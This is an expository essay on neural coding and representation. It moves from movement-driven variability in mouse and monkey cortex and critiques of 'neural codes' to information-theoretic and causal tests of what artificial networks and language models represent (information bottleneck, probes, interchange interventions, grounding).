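If you show a mouse the same picture many times, the response of its visual cortex varies a great deal. Neuroscientists long averaged over repetitions and treated the variation as noise. In 2019 two groups filmed the animals during the recordings and found that much of the variation was related to their movements.

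Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, trained mice to grip two handles, wait for clicks or flashes on one side, and lick a spout on that side for water. They measured activity across the surface of the cortex and tried to predict it from the events of the task, the movements the task required, and everything else the mouse did, such as whisking or shifting a hind leg.

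| Used to predict cortical activity | Variance predicted alone | Variance that only this set predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Task events | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| Required movements | 17.3% | 3.6% |
| Other movements | 38.3% | 17.8% |

The task events predict the neural activity that is common to all trials, so an experimenter who knew only about them would call the remaining 82% of the variance noise. When Musall and colleagues added the other movements, they could predict another 24 percentage points of the variance, or nearly three-tenths of that "noise". They found the same pattern in more than 13,000 single neurons.

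Averaging across trials does not remove this effect, because mice tend to fidget at the same points in each trial. In one frontal area, average activity rose smoothly from the stimulus to the lick, which looks like a decision forming. The model divided the rise into a response to the stimulus, then fidgeting during the delay, then the lick.

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice, often in complete darkness. They separated signal from noise without naming a source, by splitting the neurons into two groups and looking for patterns of activity that both groups shared. Random fluctuations in individual cells would not match across the groups. In the 128 strongest shared patterns, 67% of the variance was shared between the groups. Sixteen features of the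 mouse's facial movements predicted 21% of the variance, leaving 46% that was shared but that the facial features did not predict. The remaining 33% was not shared.

This is the best attempt in neuroscience to identify signal without first choosing what the signal is about. It can show that something common underlies the activity, regardless of who is looking, but not what that something is. It counts as noise anything that only a few cells register. Stringer and colleagues also found that the number of reliable patterns kept growing as they analysed more neurons.

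They then showed the mice 32 pictures. The activity linked to facial movement continued, and its only overlap with the activity linked to the pictures was a rise or fall in most of the cells together. The same neurons took part in both, but in different combinations. The movement activity therefore did little to obscure the response to the pictures, even though anyone studying vision would treat it as noise.

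*Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* (Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues, 2025) later refined the result by using three methods to predict the activity of more than 50,000 neurons across the mouse brain from video. A neural network that worked directly from the pixels explained, on average, more than four times as much variance as a model that tracked only the nose, tongue and jaw. Because the recordings were identical, the amount of "noise" depended on the power of the model, as the amount of usable information does. Some neurons with highly reliable responses were unpredictable from the video and seemed to follow the tones that the mice heard. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* similarly reports activity that is related to earlier trials and that posture and movement alone do not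 explain.

Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, repeated the mouse analysis on 900 recordings of single cells or small groups of cells in two macaques and got a different result. Movements helped to predict 67% of the recordings while the animals looked around freely, but only 5% while they kept their eyes on a fixed point. The movements mattered mostly because they changed the image on the retina. If the eyes move between repeats of the same picture, some of the apparent noise is therefore an ordinary response to a different image.

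### A code that only the experimenter can read

The experimenters in these studies knew what was on the screen and had film of the animal, but the brain has neither. Romain Brette, who argued that Tononi's theory treats a scientist's uncertainty as the system's own, makes a similar complaint about most talk of neural codes. He gives three arguments in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018).

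A neural code depends on details of the experiment that the spikes do not carry. Suppose that a cell fires 40 spikes a second for a vertical line at high contrast. It fires 20 for the same line at low contrast, and also for a line tilted by 30 degrees at high contrast. An experimenter who keeps the contrast high can work out the tilt from the firing rate, but a cell that receives only the spikes cannot tell the tilted line from the low-contrast vertical one.

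Brette's second argument is that a code, like a cipher, carries information only by reference to things whose meaning somebody already knows. The brain has no such key, so it has to build its knowledge of the world from how its sensations change when it acts. His third argument is that spikes cause movements, which change the next sensation in a continuing loop, whereas experimenters treat the brain as a chain running from stimulus to response.

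In *Philosophy of the Spike*, Brette (2015) had already applied this to the old debate about whether neurons use the rate or the timing of spikes. He thought researchers were asking which of the two varies with the stimulus, when they should have asked which one affects other neurons. H1 illustrates the difference. Strong and colleagues showed that the timing of its spikes carries information down to 2 milliseconds, but the direct method cannot show that the fly's other neurons respond to differences that fine.

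The journal published 27 commentaries on the 2018 article, and Brette (2019) replied to them in *Neural coding*. Schultz and Gava proposed that a neural code is the set of rules that map events in the world onto neural activity. By that definition, the cells that set the heart's rhythm encode running speed, since they fire faster when the animal runs. Schultz and Gava objected that this would not be a reasonable coding analysis. Brette answered that they needed to explain what makes an analysis reasonable.

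Garson defended the coding metaphor on historical grounds. He argued that the physiologist Edgar Adrian, working in the early twentieth century, could hardly have asked how spikes relate to the strength of a stimulus without thinking of a code. Brette replied that meteorologists study how atmospheric pressure relates to rain without saying that one encodes the other. He seems right that studying a correlation doesn't require the idea of a code. But Garson also said that the metaphor let Adrian ask what spikes are for, and nobody needs to ask what air pressure is for. Brette accepted that biology has to explain how behaviour can be appropriate, but denied that this requires codes.

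Lehky and Sereno agreed that defining codes by reference to outside things is a problem, and suggested looking at the relations between responses in large populations of neurons. More neurons help with the first argument, because other cells may vary with contrast and so remove the ambiguity. They do not help with the second because, as Brette says, it is the observer who notices how the responses to different stimuli relate to one another. Lässig had the same problem with his digit networks, whose geometry identified the neurons only for someone with a labelled reference.

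Mirski and Bickhard went further than Brette, arguing that an encoding always needs an interpreter who already knows both what it stands for and how the two correspond, which leads to an infinite regress of interpreters. This argument is too strong, because the receivers in Skyrms's signalling games learn to respond correctly without ever knowing what a signal stands for. A neuron's receivers might likewise only have to respond in ways that work. Brette himself allows that it can be legitimate to treat the passage from light to nerve signals as communication, because it does cross from one domain to another through a bottleneck.

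He argues convincingly against treating correlations as codes, and his criticism applies to much everyday usage in neuroscience. His argument against codes altogether is weaker, because it depends on the assumption that a code needs a reader who recovers the original message.

### Reading a picture from a scan

Decoders raise the same issue more strikingly. In functional magnetic resonance imaging, a scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2005 Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong trained a program on such scans and could then use it to tell which of eight line orientations a person was looking at. Newspapers often call such results mind-reading.

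A successful decoder gives a lower bound on the information that brain activity contains about a picture. The decoder has access only to the activity, so by the data processing inequality its output cannot contain more information about the picture than the activity does. Stringer and colleagues trained a decoder on the mouse recordings, using 32 dimensions of the activity linked to pictures, and it misidentified the picture only 10% of the time. Choosing among 32 equally likely pictures takes 5 bits, and Fano's inequality shows that an error rate this low is possible only if the activity contains at least 4 bits about the picture. The bound is on the information available to someone who has already seen many examples of activity labelled with the correct picture.

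In 2016 Lee de-Wit and three colleagues argued that brain imaging had confused two receivers. Shannon's theory requires a receiver for which a signal reduces uncertainty. In most imaging studies that receiver is the experimenter, but in a theory of the brain it needs to be the rest of the cortex. In their commentary on Brette, de-Wit and his colleagues therefore said that researchers should ask what the brain might be able to decode from its own activity. Brette objected that even this is a metaphor, since the brain does not turn its spikes back into line orientations. He has a point about the word "decode", but researchers can drop it and still ask whether a difference in activity in one area affects activity elsewhere and what the animal does.

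In 2019 the philosophers and neuroscientists Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein called this faulty inference "the decoder's dictum". According to the dictum, if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They think this is false, because a decoder can use any regularity in the data, including ones that the brain ignores. The work on line orientation shows how hard it is to know which regularity a decoder has found. Neurons that prefer the same orientation lie in columns much narrower than the scanner's blocks, and researchers at first thought that the decoder picked up slight imbalances between columns in each block. In 2011 Jeremy Freeman and colleagues traced the decoder's success to a much coarser map of orientation across the visual cortex.

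There is direct evidence that the brain does not use everything an experimenter can decode. In 2007 Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people who were sorting objects into categories. A decoder could find information about the category both in early visual areas and in the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to the shapes of objects. The pattern in the lateral occipital cortex was clearer when people answered correctly, but the pattern in the early areas was just as clear when they answered wrongly, so they apparently were not using the early pattern to answer.

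Ritchie and his co-authors recommend this kind of comparison with behaviour. It is better evidence than decoding alone, but it still shows only a correlation. Attention, for example, could sharpen the pattern and improve the answer without the sharper pattern causing the better answer.

### Varying, being used and being wrong

Several groups have proposed stricter tests for a neural code. *Time Is of the Essence*, a review of neural codes, reserves the word "code" for activity that causally drives neural computation, and identifies a code by how the rest of the nervous system uses it. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* (2025) likewise requires a causal relationship as well as a correlation.

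The neuroscientists Ben Baker, Benjamin Lansdell and Konrad Kording distinguished three aspects of representation in 2022. Neural activity must correlate with the thing it represents and have a characteristic effect on behaviour, and that behaviour must serve some goal. The goal makes error possible, as function does in Millikan's theory, but they offer their criteria as a guide to what experimenters should measure.

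In a framework circulated in 2024 and published in 2026, Stephan Pohl and colleagues test whether a neural response is sensitive to a feature, specific to that feature, invariant when other features change, and used downstream. Invariance is hard to achieve. In the mouse recordings, a typical cell in the visual cortex fails this test because its activity varies with both the picture and the mouse's movements. A weighted combination of many cells can come much closer to passing. This suggests looking for representations in patterns across a population rather than in single cells with a favourite stimulus.

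H1 shows how much these tests add to a measurement in bits. Its activity varies with movement across the visual field, at 78 bits a second, and helps the fly steer. Whether it can also be wrong depends on what it is about. When the whole scene sweeps past a flying fly, the fly is usually turning, and H1 is presumably useful because it helps correct unwanted turns. In the 1998 experiment, the fly could not move and only the stripes moved. H1's activity was false almost continuously if it is about the fly's own turning, but mostly accurate if it is about movement across the eye. The direct method gives 78 bits a second in either case. Recording from a fly turning outdoors would not settle which it is about, because there the turning and the movement across the eye always go together.

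### Changing the activity

The most direct way to test a proposed content for neural activity is to change the activity and see whether the animal behaves as if the world had changed accordingly. Daniel Salzman, William Newsome and colleagues did this in the early 1990s in a series of experiments on MT, an area of the monkey's visual cortex where neighbouring neurons tend to respond most to movement in the same direction.

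The monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some of which moved together while the rest moved at random, and reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. For each experiment, the researchers placed an electrode among neurons that respond most strongly to the same direction, such as up, and asked the monkey to choose between up and down. On a random half of the trials, they passed a weak current through the electrode to make those neurons fire more. If the neurons' activity stands for upward movement, the current should make the monkey answer "up" more often, however the dots move.

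They reported 139 such experiments in 1992. The current had a statistically significant effect in 89 of them, and in 86 of those it pushed the monkey's answers towards the neurons' preferred direction. If the current had only disturbed or distracted the monkeys, there would be no reason to expect that shift.

This result shows much more than a correlation. The activity varied with the direction of movement, the rest of the brain used it, and the researchers could make it wrong. When the dots moved down and the current made the monkey answer "up", the monkey lost its reward, so the error was not just in the experimenter's description. The experiment shows less about exactly what the activity stands for, because "up" was one of only two answers and the monkeys had learned to give it for a reward.

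Another intervention produced an error about the animal's own body. In a study published in *Science*, William Allen and colleagues recorded about 24,000 neurons across the brains of mice that worked for water until they had drunk their fill. Activity across the whole brain changed as thirst wore off. The researchers then used light to switch on a small group of thirst-sensing neurons in mice that no longer needed water. Activity across the brain returned to its earlier, thirsty pattern, and the mice started drinking again.

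If that pattern represents a shortage of water in the body, the researchers had made it false. But it could instead work like an instruction to drink, which could not be false. The mouse does the same thing in both cases, so the experiment shows that the brain uses the pattern but not whether the pattern is a report or a command.

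## What it means to say that an artificial network represents information

Experimenters can record every unit of an artificial neural network, repeat any run exactly and overwrite any internal state. They can do none of this with a fly or a mouse. But researchers still disagree about how much information a network's layers hold and whether the network uses it, because both answers depend on choices that better recordings cannot settle.

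### Twelve bits in every layer

A simple network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activity and applies a fixed curve to it, the activation function. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors. In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that a good layer keeps what the input reveals about the correct answer and discards the rest. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the answer and $T$ the layer's activity, such a layer minimises

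$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the answer matters. This is the information bottleneck.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on small networks. The inputs were the 4,096 strings of 12 binary digits, all equally likely, and the answer was yes or no. To calculate mutual information, they sorted each unit's activity, which lay between −1 and 1, into 30 equal bins. The layers gained information about the answer in a short first phase of training, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this loss compression, attributed it to the randomness of the training method, and thought it largely explained why networks do well on new data.

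But 4,096 equally likely inputs have an entropy of exactly 12 bits, and nothing in such a network is random once its weights are set. If no two inputs produce the same activity in a layer, the activity identifies the input, and therefore

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T) = 12 - 0 = 12 \text{ bits}$$

The layer also holds all the information the input carries about the answer, which was 0.99 bit in this task. This figure and the layer's 12 bits about the input are the same before and after training, so the layer has not compressed anything. Both figures hold even for a layer with a single unit, since one number can easily take 4,096 different values.

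The reported changes came from dividing activity into bins, as *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) showed with a single unit. The unit multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near −1 and 1. If the input is normally distributed and there are 30 bins, the binned activity holds 2.6 bits at a weight of 0.1, where it occupies only a few bins near zero. It holds 4.9 bits at a weight of 1 and 2.0 bits at a weight of 10, where most inputs land in the two end bins. Since weights usually grow during training, the measured information rises and then falls.

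Saxe and colleagues also found no such fall in hidden layers that used ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When the bins were narrower near −1 and 1, even most tanh layers stopped compressing. With bins as fine as the computer's own precision, the measured information stayed at 12 bits in most layers throughout training. Random sampling of the training data did not explain compression either, because networks that trained on all the data at every step compressed just as much. Some networks compressed but did badly on new data, and others did well without compressing.

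Adding noise for the analysis has the same drawback as choosing bins. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another. If we divide the first weight by 10 and multiply the second by 10, every output stays the same. But if the input has a variance of 1, the first weight starts at 1 and the analyst adds noise with a variance of 1 to the intermediate value, this rescaling reduces the measured information from 0.50 bit to 0.007 bit.

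### When the noise belongs to the network

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) added noise to every hidden unit while the network ran, which makes the information in a layer finite and dependent on the weights. In some networks this information fell during training, because the activity patterns for inputs with the same answer moved closer together until the noise blurred them. A version with constrained weights showed almost no compression and classified 98% of new inputs correctly, against 97% for the unconstrained version. The team concluded that the earlier binned measurements had been tracking this clustering. Geiger (2020) came to a similar view after reviewing the literature in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*.

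The noise level was still a choice. When recognising handwritten digits, networks with no noise made about 50 errors, and networks with noise of 0.1 made about 51. Performance therefore does not determine which noise level in that range is right.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided having to choose bins by training networks whose units could take only 256 values, which served as the bins. They could then compute the mutual information exactly. On the 12-digit task, the output layer compressed in every case. The last hidden layer also compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU. On images of digits, a network with a two-unit bottleneck compressed a little, while wider networks lost almost no information. So compression happens in some networks, but it is not a general feature of learning.

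Whether a layer gains or loses information during training also depends on the source chosen. Saxe and colleagues trained a network on inputs of 100 values, of which only 30 affected the answer. With noise added for the analysis, the layer's information about the other 70 rose at first and then fell, while its information about the whole input kept rising. Networks can therefore learn to ignore irrelevant input without compressing the input overall.

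### Language models keep the whole prompt

The 12-bit argument also applies to language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same final state in a model of the usual design. The difference between the two states is a very smooth function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. At least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different states, which rules out the first possibility, so random starting weights have zero chance of giving them the same state. Training does not change this, because its steps cannot squeeze a set of weights with volume into a set without volume.

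The team compared billions of pairs of states in six language models and found no match. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the states in one layer, by trying candidates for the first token until one fits, then the second, and so on. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, so rounding could in principle make two states equal. But the states they compared were much further apart than the threshold they had set for a match.

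*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) reports two phases like Tishby's in the training of OLMo2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The model first gained information about the coming text, then lost information about the text it had read. The method scales every state to the same length, measures how close it lies to each of a set of random directions, and computes an entropy from these soft assignments. The 1-billion-parameter version never compressed its input much. Across 47 open models, those that held more information about the output for each bit about the input tended to score higher on benchmarks (correlation 0.52).

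The two results are compatible. If a state identifies the text so far, its exact information about the latest token equals that token's entropy, both before and after training. So the fall that Conklin and colleagues measured must reflect how the states are arranged, as seen at the resolution of their method. They do not claim to estimate the true entropy, and they keep the method and text sample fixed to compare models. The arrangement matters, since it helps predict performance, but the model has not lost information about its input in Shannon's sense. *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise cites evidence that even late layers contain very rich information.

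### Probes and random tags

Researchers more often ask whether a layer represents a particular property, such as each word's part of speech. They train a probe to predict the property from the layer's activity and treat high accuracy as evidence that the layer represents it.

In 2020 Tiago Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that the data processing inequality makes one version of this question trivial. The network computes its layers from the sentence, so no layer can hold more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If the sentence can be recovered from the layer, the layer holds exactly as much, even in a network with random weights. They concluded that anyone measuring information should use the most powerful probe available, because a weaker one underestimates it.

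John Hewitt and Percy Liang had worried in 2019 about the opposite error. A powerful probe might learn to recognise parts of speech by itself, using the layer only to find out which word it is looking at. They therefore invented control tasks. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence, so a probe can predict the tags only by memorising them word by word. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones is its selectivity. They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

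| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes do equally well on the real tags, but the larger one can memorise almost any list of tags, so its success is weak evidence about how ELMo organises grammar. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6%), but more selective (31.4 points).

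Pimentel's advice applies when asking how much information a layer holds, and Hewitt and Liang's when asking how accessible that information is. Usable information makes the second question precise because it is defined relative to a set of models, here the permitted probes. One reason to start with linear probes is that units in the next layer begin by taking weighted sums, so a linear probe roughly shows what one of them could pick up in a single step.

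The dispute about probes continues, but some comparisons depend less on the decoder's size than the measured amounts do. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of a layer's input a decoder could reconstruct from the layer's output in nine networks that classify images. In seven of them, for layers whose filters cover more than one position, the recoverable share of the variance fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. Larger decoders recovered more wherever a layer had a real bottleneck. But in 18 of 20 cases, the smallest and largest decoders gave the same result on whether a layer preserved more with trained weights than with random weights.

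### Readable features in a random network

Tests on networks with random weights have also raised doubts about a more recent tool, the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers often have a language model read the passages where the feature is most active and write an explanation. They then score the explanation by how well it can be used to predict where else the feature will be active.

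In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia language models and to copies with random weights, and the scores were similar in many settings. A high score therefore cannot show that a feature is part of what the model learned to compute.

The features that the tool finds in a random network may be genuine. A random network keeps different texts distinct, so a feature that is active whenever the word "mango" appears carries information about that word. But it is a mistake to credit the network with a regularity that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful, but they recommend routinely comparing against random networks and testing how abstract the features are. A feature that responds to one word could come straight from the input, but one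 that responds to the same idea in many different wordings is harder to explain that way.

### Swapping one state for another

Probes and features don't show that the network uses the information a researcher can read from it. Researchers can test that by changing the activity, as Salzman and Newsome did in monkeys, but with much finer control. They write a simple algorithm for the task and check whether changing part of the network's state changes its output as changing one of the algorithm's variables would.

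Suppose a sentence says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to, and the model has to supply the next word, "Juana". A simple algorithm uses one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and answers with the other person. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on this sentence, where the second person named is the giver.
2. Run it on a different sentence, where the first person named is the giver, and save its state at some layer.
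3. Run it on the Juana sentence again, but replace the part of the state that supposedly holds the variable with the saved part.
4. The algorithm would now answer "Kristi". Check whether the model does too.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Since the variable may be spread over many units, researchers first apply a reversible function $\phi$, the alignment map, which turns the state into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and then apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to the original ones. They train $\phi$ so that the swaps produce the algorithm's answer.

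Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is almost empty if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. Pimentel is one of the authors. Under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The assumptions are that:

- the possible inputs can be listed;
- every layer keeps them distinct;
- every layer has, for each possible answer, some state that produces it;
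- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers;
- the network solves the task.

The result is easier to understand if we think of $\phi$ as a lookup table. The state identifies the sentence, so $\phi$ can look up who gave the mango and write the answer into the coordinates that the researcher will swap. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ looks up a state that makes the model output "Kristi". The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The algorithm is then in $\phi$, and the network provides little more than a set of distinguishable states.

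The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about the mango. A flexible map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, whatever their size. It also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the two smaller trained models, which never learned the task. On a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, a small network had seemed under linear maps to hold the relevant variables in its first two layers and lose them in the third, but that pattern disappeared with flexible maps.

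### What could limit the mapping

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the network stores in other ways, but allowing any map makes the test too easy. Sutter and colleagues think there is no principled way to balance these problems, and several candidate limits do have weaknesses.

The first option is to allow only linear maps, on the grounds that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do have clearly non-linear states. The lack of examples in large models is weaker evidence than it sounds, since most searches have used linear maps.

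Whether a representation is linear can also depend on how researchers define the variable. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Non-linear probes were good at telling from the model's activity whether a square held a black or a white piece, but linear probes were poor at it. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes were good at telling whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to that player and which colour that player has, just as a received digit depends on both the digit sent and whether it was flipped. No weighted sum can combine two such facts to give the colour or the digit.

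Another possible requirement is that the map work on new examples. This rules out a pure lookup table, but Sutter and colleagues scored their maps on sentences held back from training, and the random networks still passed because the map had learned the task from the training sentences.

A third candidate would allow a map as much computing power as the layers after the state, because the network could not use anything harder to extract. This limit at least doesn't depend on the researcher's preferences. But the second half of a model with 410 million parameters is probably more powerful than the eight-layer map that matched its random version, so the limit would allow that map. Later layers could extract much more than they actually do.

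The most useful check so far is a comparison with a network that cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began. A linear map did badly at first, improved roughly in step with the model and came close to a perfect match only at the end. The linear result is therefore evidence about what the model learned, unlike the eight-layer result. The comparison doesn't identify one correct map, because maps with one or two layers also improved as the model trained.

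The comparison could be made finer by also counting the bits needed to describe each map. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed something similar for probes in 2020, using minimum description length. If two maps match an algorithm equally well, the one with the shorter description leaves more of the computation to the network. As with models of a string, this ranks the maps without drawing a sharp line between what is in the network and what is in the map.

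### Whether a model's states are about anything

A successful swap with a simple map shows that the model uses a state in a certain role. The state might still concern only words, with no connection to people or mangoes. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem about older AI systems, which manipulated symbols by rules. He compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that language models face a version of the problem, because they learn from text and compute with lists of numbers.

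Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and think the problem concerns only referential grounding, which connects a state to the thing it is about. The others are connections to the senses and the body, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, and to sources of knowledge. They conclude that some language models do have referential grounding, especially those fine-tuned with human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and training strengthens whatever produced the preferred ones. They appeal to theories that explain content by causes and history, as with the content of a vervet's call. If raters prefer true answers, training keeps a state partly because it matches how things are, so the state can be wrong when it doesn't match.

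*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) criticises work on whether language models refer to things for treating it as irrelevant whether they understand anything. It also questions why reference to outside objects should be the goal, citing the philosopher William Rapaport's point that the things a system's symbols connect to are themselves internal. The first complaint seems misplaced. On Millikan's theory, a bacterium's magnet can misrepresent where the oxygen is, and nobody thinks the bacterium understands oxygen. The argument is about reference, which would be a modest achievement without understanding.

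A follower of Searle would object that people choose the rewards, so any content in the model is borrowed from them, like a timetable's. But trainers also choose a sniffer dog's rewards, and when the dog wrongly expects to find drugs in a suitcase, the mistake is the dog's. Who chose the rewards therefore does not settle whose content it is. Searle's underlying objection is that a model, unlike a dog, is not conscious, but theories of content based on use do not accept that content requires consciousness.

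It is harder to say what grounding a model has before any human feedback. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) distinguishes referential grounding from relational grounding, which consists of relations among words or among internal states, and argues against ignoring the organisation that training on human language produces. Relations alone cannot fix reference. If we swapped "rain" and "dry" everywhere in a model's training text, the resulting model could have exactly the same internal relations with only the labels exchanged, like the digits on the weather station's inverted line. Lässig's digit networks had the same limitation. The two models differ in the history of their training text, since in one case people wrote "rain" when it was raining. Coelho Mollo and Millière can appeal to that history, and they allow that some models without human feedback achieve reference in limited domains.

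Conklin and colleagues provide some recent evidence on the role of feedback. They measured how much information the states of 47 models held about which of two answers people preferred. This amount had a correlation of 0.76 with benchmark performance. In two families of models, training after pretraining could increase this amount while barely changing how much information the states held about the text. This supports one premise of the argument from feedback, that such training can make a model's states more sensitive to something people care about, but it does not show that the states become more sensitive to truth.

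Raters may reward a popular misconception and mark down the correct answer. If they do, training keeps the states that lead to answers people accept, whether or not those answers are true. Whether such a state is accurate depends on what it is about, as with the frog that snaps at a lead pellet. A state that leads a model to repeat a misconception is false if it is about the world, and accurate if it is about what people will accept. A theory based on use seems to favour the second reading wherever the answers approved in training were not the true ones.

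Developers also train models on tasks that don't depend on approval, such as writing a program that has to run correctly. If training kept a state because it predicted whether programs would run, the state is more plausibly about the program. If it predicts that a program will run and the program crashes, the state is false, whatever any rater thinks.
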